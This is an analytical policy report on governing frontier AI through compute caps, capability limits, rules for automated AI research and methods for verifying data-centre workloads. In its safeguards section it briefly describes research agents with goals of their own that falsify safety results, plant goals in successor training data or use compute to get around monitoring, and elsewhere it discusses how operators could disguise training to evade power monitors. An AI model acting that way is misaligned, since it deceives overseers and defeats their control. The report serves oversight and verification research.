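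Anthropic has applied a similar rule to itself. It postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January 2027 to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). It may wait longer if the improvements fall short, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This is some evidence that a developer can make a training run conditional on safety. But Anthropic alone decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and Diario TI reports that Amodei calls the company's voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

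To turn either proposal into a treaty, governments would need a test that both sides accepted and that gave a result early enough. A developer can calculate the FLOP of a training run in advance, but it may discover what the model can do only once the model exists and somebody can steal it. OpenAI's choice of perplexity partly addresses this problem. To see how the measure works, suppose that a model gives the next three words of a document probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

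perplexity = (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

A model with a perplexity of 4 predicts text as well, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. During pre-training, perplexity has tended to fall fairly regularly as developers add compute, so a developer can estimate the final value from smaller runs. Regulators could then decide whether to allow the main run before it starts.

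A low perplexity does not show whether a model can break into a computer, though. Later stages of training can add such skills without making the model better at predicting text. The result also depends on which text the testers use, and a developer that knew the text could train on it. OpenAI would therefore add other evaluations, but many of them can be run only after at least some training, which brings back the problem of timing.

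Under a capability limit, the size of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run would not matter. The developer would estimate how capable the model would become and, if it was likely to cross a threshold, demonstrate the required safeguards first. Two runs of this size could be treated differently if one used better methods, and a much smaller run could also need approval. This is the main advantage over a compute cap, which treats efficient and wasteful runs alike. PauseAI combines the two approaches by adding a rule for models it expects to be more capable than GPT-4, but it admits that this rule may be hard to enforce.

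### Why a fixed cap weakens, and how each design adjusts

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10^24 once 3^n = 500, where n is the number of years:

n = ln(500) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 5.7

If nobody lowered the cap, in less than six years a developer could legally train a model as capable as Grok 4. Small clusters would become a problem even sooner. The table shows what it would take to match the most capable model the cap allows at the start, which needs 10^24 FLOP today.

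| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s needed to finish in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 |

MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the computing power of most consumer hardware, so by the fourth year an ordinary PC might be enough. The calculation assumes that improvements help small runs as much as large ones, which may not be true. It also assumes that research continues at its past rate, which Scher and colleagues want to prevent by restricting research. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at once.

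Under the draft, a technical body would test new models to see whether the cap was still low enough. In an emergency the Director-General could lower it, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either the United States or China could therefore block a lower cap by refusing to agree, and the old cap would grow weaker every year as algorithms became more efficient. If the cap instead fell automatically each year unless both countries agreed to cancel the cut, neither could block it alone. A review conference would also meet every three years, but at the past rate algorithms would become 27 times as efficient between conferences.

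In the conditional treaty, the AI safety institutes would revise the threshold. They could set it low from the start, because a developer that crossed it would face an audit rather than a ban. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, Miotti and Wasil want member states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold they propose. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think thresholds may need revision as often as every couple of months. At the past rate, algorithms become three times as efficient in a year but only about 1.2 times as efficient in two months. Diplomats are unlikely to meet every two months, so revising thresholds that often would give technical staff a lot of power over an expensive industry.

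As algorithms improve, private companies can build increasingly capable models below a joint project's compute threshold, and the project loses its monopoly over the most capable ones. If its members lower the threshold to restore the monopoly, they take work away from companies that had been doing it legally. The risk levels that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose would not need this correction, but regulators would have to judge each model's risk.

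Capability limits do not weaken as algorithms improve, because they apply to what a model can do. But the tests become less useful over time, as METR's have begun to, and a limit that depended on them would need new tests. A compute cap has to come down to keep the same effect, whereas OpenAI expects its limits to rise as safeguards improve. Governments would have to decide each time whether the safeguards were good enough, and companies on both sides would want them to say yes.

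## Extending the rules to systems that do research

A compute cap applies to each training run separately, but most AI research consists of choosing ideas, writing code and running many small experiments to see which ideas are worth testing in a large run. When AI agents take over that work, their reasoning counts as inference, and each experiment may be far below any threshold. A laboratory could therefore automate its research while obeying the cap.

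### What a training cap leaves out

How much this matters depends on how much compute a useful discovery takes. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. A limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the improvements. A limit on total computation equal to the amount used to train GPT-2 would also have allowed about half. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts that limit at about 10^21 FLOP. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

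These are small amounts of computation. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed do 10^21 FLOP in less than four days, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 without declaring them. The experiments behind the original transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A quarter of the improvements took almost no computation because they are faster ways to do the same arithmetic, though testing them can briefly require many chips.

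Barnett's figures could understate or overstate the compute that research needs. They leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and unpublished discoveries at companies like OpenAI. But researchers under a cap would economise, so they may need less compute than they used in the past. Among improvements that took significant compute, the total has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median improvement will take about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level could start to slow research. Barnett also helped to write the draft agreement, and his result supports its ban on research.

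*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to think that a cap would slow research. The researchers removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also trained transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extrapolating to runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimate that all the improvements from 2012 to 2023 together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. At 10^16 FLOP, the factor might be only about 20.

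The switch to transformers and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data account for 88% of the larger gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Researchers who could run only small experiments would miss the benefits of such ideas, and might not recognise which ideas offered them.

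The two studies are compatible, because the transformer took little compute to invent and became valuable at scale. A cap would delay the benefits of such a discovery more than the discovery itself. But a cap of 10^24 FLOP is about 77 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the 3,360-fold gain, so it would have allowed all of that gain. It would block only the benefits that appear in runs larger than the cap. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and stops in 2023, before models trained to reason at length became widespread.

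Their results suggest that a fixed cap might weaken more slowly than Scher and colleagues fear. They estimate that efficiency improved about 2.1-fold a year, not threefold, and part of that improvement came from growing compute. At 2.1-fold a year, a model like Grok 4 would fit under the 10^24 cap after roughly eight years instead of six.

The gap is easiest to see in an example. Suppose that a company has its agents test 100 ideas, with one experiment of 10^21 FLOP for each:

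100 × 10^21 = 10^23 FLOP

One hundred experiments of 10^21 FLOP each would total 10^23 FLOP, ten times the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. None would need approval, because each experiment uses only a tenth of the threshold. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could finish all 100 in about 72 days.

The draft partly addresses this problem, because its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", which try many settings for a model. An inspector could argue that the 100 experiments form one search and so need approval. The company could reply that it was testing 100 separate ideas. Even if the inspector won, the combined total would still be a tenth of the amount the draft bans.

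The cap also does not count the agents' own reasoning, and counting it would make little difference. Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose that the agents' model uses 100 billion parameters per token and that they get through ten million tokens per experiment:

2 × 10^11 × 10^7 × 100 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP

The reasoning uses a fifth as much compute as a single experiment. The token count is invented, but even if it were ten times higher, the reasoning would add only 2% to the total compute. A rule on automated research therefore has to take into account what the inference is used for.

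Barnett discusses a cap on an organisation's total compute in a given period, such as 10^21 FLOP per month. The 100 experiments would then take more than eight years. But many of the improvements he studied would fit within one month's budget. A company with millions of customers also needs far more than 10^21 FLOP per month to serve them, so regulators would have to exempt customer inference and would again need to know which inference was research.

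### Seven rules and three hard cases

Several proposals would regulate the research, the models that do it or the companies where it happens. The table shows how they would apply to three hard cases: a laboratory where a person approves every step without reading it, agents that do only safety research, and an ordinary coding assistant.

| Rule | Unread approval | Safety-only research | Coding assistant |
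|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on listed research | Makes no difference | Illegal if it also improves general-purpose models | Legal, except for work on banned topics |
| Limits on models that can do AI research | Makes no difference | Loses its best agents | Future assistants would be much worse |
| Human approval | Complies on paper | Needs approval | Complies, if a person directs it |
| Four safeguards | Breaks the duty to understand the work | Same duties as other research | Same duties once AI does most of the work |
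| Shifting resources | Depends on the oversight rules | Gains staff and compute | Little affected below the threshold |
| Outside evaluators | They would probably notice | They could check the label | They could see how much it does |
| Duties to report | Usually nothing to report | Reportable after a serious incident | Reportable after a serious incident |

### A ban on listed research

Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research by subject. The restrictions would cover training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. A technical division would classify each activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that states must monitor it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal. States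 would promise not to fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. A company could not avoid the ban by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

The ban depends on the subject of the research, so nobody has to decide how autonomous an agent is. Prohibited research is illegal whether a person read it, approved it without reading it, or never saw it. A company could still use its coding assistant for permitted work. Each state would set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, which a mathematician could use if a theorem turned out to speed up training.

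Safety research is a harder case. Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors could fall under the ban because it improved the training of a stronger model. The draft prohibits only improvements that "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that some ideas look modest until somebody tests them at scale, researchers and regulators may not know in advance whether the ban covers an idea.

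Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary because progress would otherwise continue through better algorithms. They also worry about approaches other than deep learning, which might need so little compute that a chip register would not help.

Scher expects that making frontier research illegal would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. Most of the reduction would come from the fear of prison and the loss of investment. Automation would weaken the deterrent, because a project would need fewer people willing to risk prison. If 5% of the effort remained and agents made each remaining researcher 20 times as productive, the total would return to its previous level, though the project would still need chips for its experiments.

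A ban on publishing could also fail in American courts. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of the US Atomic Energy Act, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in private. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech. A similar rule for AI would affect far more people, since about 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences.

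### Where two arms treaties drew the line

The draft's other precedents for restricting research are mostly national laws, wartime operations and the voluntary guidelines on genetic engineering from a 1975 scientific conference. Two arms treaties of 1972 were more cautious about restricting research.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons, but its main prohibition does not mention research. Scientists study dangerous germs to make vaccines, and the same experiment can serve defence or attack. The convention's test is therefore whether an activity has a peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors to check. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, parts of which it could present as medical research. An exemption for AI safety research would invite the same abuse unless somebody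 could check what the work was for.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union prohibited the development, testing and deployment of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that "development" began when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing. One important reason for drawing the line there, he said, was that work inside a laboratory was hard to verify with satellites and other national means of surveillance.

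In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed it to develop and test defences based on new physical principles, such as lasers. The Senate resisted, and the Clinton administration later returned to the narrower reading. Even a limit that both sides can observe therefore leaves room for dispute about what the treaty covers.

The closest equivalent of a field test in AI is a large training run, which takes many chips and a lot of electricity. A treaty that followed the ABM approach would regulate those runs but not laboratory work, much as a compute cap does. That may be enough if most ideas can be proven only at scale. Unlike a missile defence, however, an AI system can be used without leaving the laboratory, and such systems can already help to build their successors. States that wanted to slow automated research would therefore have to regulate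 some work that their rivals can't see.

### Limits on models that can do research

Another approach is to prevent models from becoming good at AI research. Scher suggests that an agreement might cap code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research.

A percentage is a loose limit when the dataset is large. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 5% of that is 740 billion, more than twice the total of about 300 billion tokens on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. A ceiling on the number of coding tokens would not loosen as datasets grew, but regulators would still have to decide whether a mathematics textbook with short programs in it counts as code. A developer could start with a compliant model and teach it to program afterwards, so the ceiling would also have to cover fine-tuning.

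The tests are also limited because nobody can currently establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. A low score may mean that the testers asked the wrong questions. Scher would expect testers to fine-tune the model and try other ways to bring out hidden skills, but even this wouldn't prove that the model lacked those skills.

Models that can do some AI research already exist, so limits on building new models would have to be paired with limits on running existing ones. Scher considers a list of approved models more suitable than a list of banned ones, because regulators can't rule out that an unlisted model can do the research. The list could be enforced only on chips that inspectors monitor, and inference needs relatively few chips, so someone could still run an unapproved model on unmonitored ones. Anthropic has tried to withhold research ability from a general-purpose model through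 its restrictions on Claude Fable 5.

These limits would make it less important for people to read what they approve, since the agents could not do much research anyway. But safety researchers would lose the same agents, and future coding assistants would be affected most. Programming is one of the main uses of current models, so customers whose work has nothing to do with developing AI would lose much of the benefit.

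### Human approval and the four safeguards

A laboratory could approve every step without reading it and still claim to comply with the scientists' 2024 red line, which requires explicit human approval and assistance. Regulators could reduce this problem by choosing carefully what people have to approve. In the programme of 100 experiments, approving each experiment would mean about ten decisions a week, which leaves time to read the plans, while approving every action the agents took might mean thousands a day. A rule could also require whoever approved an experiment to explain it to an inspector afterwards. But at a company that runs thousands of experiments a week, people would have to approve them in batches and would understand less about each.

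Clymer and colleagues proposed four safeguards after a two-day workshop with 20 experts from several countries. Their co-authors include researchers at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, which suggests that Chinese and Western experts can agree on at least a minimum. Developers should:

- understand the details of training and testing that matter for safety, even when agents do the work
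- have tools to detect agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting an unauthorised training run
- quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that AI-accelerated research creates or worsens
- protect their software well enough that neither people nor AI systems can steal it

Developers should have the first two safeguards by the time agents do most of their research and engineering. They need the other two before agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little compute and little human help. Clymer and colleagues, who define catastrophic capabilities as enough to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions, think agents may never be able to do this.

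The safeguards are designed to prevent agents with goals of their own from falsifying the results of safety experiments, planting the same goals in the data for the next model, or using compute meant for experiments to look for ways around the monitoring. An agent that does only safety research could cause some of the worst damage, because developers rely on its results to decide whether a model is safe. It therefore makes sense that the safeguards also cover safety research, so a developer couldn't avoid them by relabelling its work.

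None of the four safeguards limits the speed of research. A laboratory could adopt all of them, automate all its research and improve its models as fast as its chips allowed. The safeguards make automated research safer at a given speed, but the case for pacing is that the speed itself may be dangerous. They are also slow to put in place. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that started then might not be ready before mid-2027.

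### Shifting resources away from risky research

IFP wants governments to plan for rapid acceleration without committing to a ban. It recommends that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, write guidelines with the help of American and foreign AI companies, chip companies and independent evaluators. The guidelines would set thresholds for unacceptable risk in automated research and specify the level of human oversight it needs. They would also list which ways of making models more capable pose less risk.

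If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider ways to move researchers and compute out of the riskiest work and into areas such as safety research, defences against misuse or making existing AI more widely available. The guidelines would include plans for keeping the companies commercially viable in the meantime. IFP does not propose figures for the thresholds. It hopes that setting them in advance would help people who disagree about the future to compromise, since someone who doubts that AI will ever speed up research that much loses little by accepting a limit that applies only if it does.

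A modest shift could make a large difference to safety. Suppose that a company that spent about 6% of its research compute on safety, as Anthropic did in one week of July, moved a quarter of the remaining 94% into safety:

94 × 0.25 = 23.5

6 + 23.5 = 29.5

Compute for safety would grow almost fivefold, while compute for other research would fall by a quarter. Safety researchers may not be able to make good use of so much compute so soon.

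This rule gives companies the strongest reason to call their work safety research. An experiment that made models both more reliable and more capable could receive compute that was meant to move away from capabilities work. An ordinary coding assistant would be unaffected unless it contributed to work above a threshold. Approving work without reading it would matter only if the guidelines specified how closely people had to supervise the work. IFP says that companies need not follow the guidelines to the letter, so this is closer to a plan for a future rule.

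A threshold for taking compute out of capabilities research could become part of an international agreement. IFP recommends that the United States use its new dialogue with China to develop such guidelines jointly. Agreeing on a threshold would be easier than agreeing on a halt, but each government would want to know that the other country's compute had not quietly been moved back into capabilities research.

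### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he was worried that AI systems increasingly help build their successors, and also cited the attack on Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, powerful agents with the wrong goals could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

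His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledges that parts of this step are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which he expects to be much harder.

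Anthropic has committed to the first step on its own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that outside evaluators would have permanent access. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model.

An evaluator inside the company can judge cases that a written definition handles badly. The evaluator could notice that staff approve experiments within seconds, ask what a "safety" project is for, or see that a coding assistant has started to choose the experiments. However, if a company has promised only that a person will approve each step, an evaluator who finds that staff approve steps without reading them can report a bad practice but not a broken promise. Evaluators would be most useful alongside a duty such as the one Clymer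 and colleagues propose, that developers understand the work their agents do.

In an international agreement, whether governments and companies accepted the evaluators would depend largely on who employed them. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow American and Chinese auditors to work inside selected high-risk organisations in both countries. A Chinese auditor at OpenAI could reassure Beijing but might also learn how to build a better model. Companies would more readily accept independent evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes, but the Chinese government would have less reason to believe an American organisation's report about an American company.

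The heads of other companies welcomed the essay. Das (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for slower AI model development amid rising risks* that Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would have very little effect on automated research, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

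Others doubted that the industry could slow down at all. Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, told Das that people who believe they can control the speed of development are deluding themselves. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, said commercial pressure and the fear of China would keep companies going. Companies give up much less by pledging to admit evaluators than they would by pledging to slow down, so the existing pledges don't yet prove either man wrong.

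### Duties to report, and the laws that already touch the matter

Reporting rules are the only ones of the seven that legislatures have begun to write into law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models that they use only internally, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those internal risks. Because the threshold determines which companies the law covers, rather than which runs, a company that has trained one model of that size must cover in its plan how its staff and agents use that model, even if every later experiment is tiny.

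New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also requires companies to publish plans that cover internal models. But IFP points out that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. A company doesn't have to say how much of its research is done by AI, how often people intervene or how much faster its models are improving. SB 53 does protect employees who report activities that they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger, and IFP thinks this could cover automated research.

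Three bills in the US Congress would go further:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. They would also send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports about some models that a company uses only internally. One category is models that have shown, "when unprompted", that they can substantially speed up or automate AI research.
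- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report AI security flaws, violations of the law or dangers to the public.

The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to regulating automated research, but the words "when unprompted" could exclude most of it, because research agents usually work on instruction. A laboratory whose agents ran the 100 experiments on instruction could argue that nothing they did was unprompted, even if the agents chose all 100 ideas themselves. Congress could avoid this argument by requiring a report whenever a model showed the ability, prompted or not.

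China's relevant text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0. The first version, from September 2024, already warned of AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself and tries to take control from people. It addressed this danger more openly than the American laws do, but it was guidance. It set no penalties and didn't legally require developers to report how much of their research AI was doing.

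Under the American laws and bills, information would go to the public or the developer's home government. Clymer and colleagues also ask developers to inform their home governments. None of this obliges one government to tell another. If OpenAI reported to the US government that its agents had begun to improve its models much faster than expected, the Chinese government would have no right to be told.

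## Verifying what declared data centres do

A duty to tell a rival government about automated research would be worth little if that government couldn't check what it was told. Suppose inspectors know where a data centre is and how many chips it holds, and its owner declares that the chips only run finished models for customers. The rival wants to know whether the chips are also training a new model, but the owner will not hand over its weights, code or customer data, because the rival could copy them.

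According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, and that the declaration covers everything the chips did. Finding hidden sites is a separate task. Researchers are working on four main methods for known sites. The table splits one of them, the use of outside meters, into power and network traffic.

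| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals to the rival | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Whether chips are training a model or running one | When the chips are busy, and roughly how busy | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
| Network taps | That the owner has not altered its traffic records | Coded fingerprints of the traffic | Designs and components, but no complete system |
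| Reports from the chips | That a genuine chip ran particular software | The identity of the software | On sale, but probably not secure against a state |
| Re-running a sample | That declared work gives the declared results | Whether the samples matched | Prototypes for small models |
| AI inspector | That code, data or outputs obey a rule | A short verdict | Early demonstrations |

### Meters outside the chips

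When a data centre trains a large model, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, and then calculate again. Each cycle takes about a second, so the site's power use rises and falls at that pace. Inference does not produce this regular pattern, because customers' requests arrive at random and finish at different times. A meter on the supply cable can record the difference without access to the software.

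In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of a GPU, the usual kind of AI chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. Disguising the work made it harder to identify. One disguise reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, though an additional test raised it back to at least 98%.

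Chips also measure their own power use and activity, so inspectors would not need to install anything. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used more than 1,400 records of such measurements and reached 98% accuracy in detecting training, but only 43% against the hardest disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator, who controls the chip, could fake the readings or replay old ones. An external probe avoids that problem as long as inspectors can protect it.

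Both studies trained their software on examples of forbidden work, so it might miss a disguise that the researchers had not thought of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tested a monitor that records what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. The test used one Nvidia H200 GPU and a very small model, with 188 episodes of training, some only five seconds long, hidden within ordinary inference. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

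The method depends on what the reference recording contains. If inspectors leave out a permitted kind of work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, so they know something is wrong. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without raising any alarm. Inspectors can check for this by running some training openly, but Kimpson found that a corrupted monitor may still pass. The study did not test an operator who adapted its disguises to the monitor.

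False alarms would also multiply at scale. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the rate held for 100,000 chips, inspectors would face:

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 alarms per hour

Verifiers would have to look for patterns across many chips or put one meter on the whole site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the second option. A meter that took at least two readings per second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise in the study hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the meter still caught at least 87% of runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

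In small experiments, disguising training this way took 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model, which would reduce the gain from cheating. But the power data came from a model of a data centre, and real sites may be messier. The meter also works by detecting a regular cycle in power use, so other machinery with a similar cycle could trigger a false alarm. Even when the meter correctly identifies inference, it can't show whether the chips are serving customers or running automated AI researchers.

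Network traffic carries more information. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes how inspectors could use it without reading it:

1. A splitter copies the light in an optical cable. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, which both sides can examine under a microscope.
2. A simple device, the network tap, turns each batch of copied traffic into a hash. This is a short code that works like a fingerprint: any change to the traffic gives a different hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the traffic.
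3. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspectors, and the owner keeps the traffic itself.
4. The inspectors can later pick any hash and require the owner to produce the matching traffic inside a sealed room in the data centre.

The hashes prevent the owner from rewriting its records, but they don't show whether the recorded work was legal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which designs such a tap, leaves that question to other methods.

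Much of the equipment has precedents. The German stock exchange operator uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. AI chips exchange far more data, however. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* says engineers still need to find out whether the split signals need amplifying and how quickly factories could produce the taps. The research note recommends starting with a demonstration at a site that only does inference, where inspectors could enclose a few hundred chips at a time. Monitoring training might require a perimeter around the whole cluster.

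An agreement could also restrict the network instead of monitoring it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text for customers, but not the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to read any code. This would do little to limit small experiments, because a single group of 128 H100s running at 40% of top speed can do 10^21 FLOP in about five and a half hours.

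### Reports from the chips themselves

AI chips can already produce signed reports about themselves. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When the chip starts, it makes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with the key. An inspector can check the signature and compare the hash with a list of approved programs. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* gives two examples. Platform attestation shows, for instance, that a device is a genuine Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of the chip and lets outsiders verify which program it is.

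Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because the evidence comes from where the calculation happens. But anyone who extracted the secret key could forge reports, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. If they aren't, an agreement that relied on this method might have to wait until owners replaced their chips.

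The inspectors also have to trust the manufacturer. An American inspector checking Nvidia chips in China might accept that, but a Chinese inspector checking Nvidia chips in Texas would be much less likely to. Inspectors could not rule out tampering by taking a chip apart. Cankaya cites researchers who built a hidden flaw into a chip by changing the chemistry of its silicon. The flaw required no extra circuits, so it is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

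One alternative is to add a separate secure processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

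### Re-running a random sample

IFP suggests checking computation the way a tax authority checks returns, with random audits that can deter cheating because nobody knows what will be audited. The data centre's owner divides its work into segments, records the program, model, input and output of each, and gives the inspectors a hash of every record. The inspectors then draw a random sample of segments, which a sealed computer reruns to check whether the outputs match.

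Suppose that the inspectors re-run 1% of segments and the owner has falsified 300. Each falsified segment has a 99% chance of escaping the sample, so:

chance that all 300 escape = 0.99^300 ≈ 5%

chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The result depends on how many segments the owner has to falsify, not on the total number of segments. The more computation the owner wants to hide, the more segments it has to falsify. If a segment is one hour's work on eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed, it contains about 1.15 × 10^19 FLOP.

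| Hidden computation | Falsified segments | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP | 30 | 26% |
| 10^21 FLOP | 87 | 58% |
| 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 300 | 95% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 868 | 99.98% |

If inspectors re-ran 1% of segments, an owner could hardly hide a run of 10^22 FLOP, the monitoring threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A single research experiment of 10^21 FLOP would have a 42% chance of escaping detection. Re-running 3.4% of segments would raise the chance of catching it to 95%. A programme of 100 such experiments would need about 8,700 falsified segments, so a 1% sample would almost certainly expose it.

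These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The records cover every segment of work that the chips do.
- The owner commits to its records before the draw and can't predict which segments the inspectors will choose.
- Every segment has the same 1% chance of selection, independently of the others.
- Re-running a false record always exposes it. If it did so only half the time, the chance of catching an owner with 300 falsified segments would fall from 95% to 78%.

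Complete records are the hardest to guarantee. If the owner uses some chips off the books, their work appears in no record and no sample can include it. Scher and Thiergart therefore discuss compute accounting, in which the owner shows that its verified work leaves too little chip time for a violation. For example, 1,000 H100s provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified records explained 700,000 of them, the remaining 20,000 could still deliver:

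20,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP

That is nearly three times the draft's monitoring threshold, but only about 3% of the amount it bans. Power meters could narrow the gap by showing whether the chips were idle during those hours.

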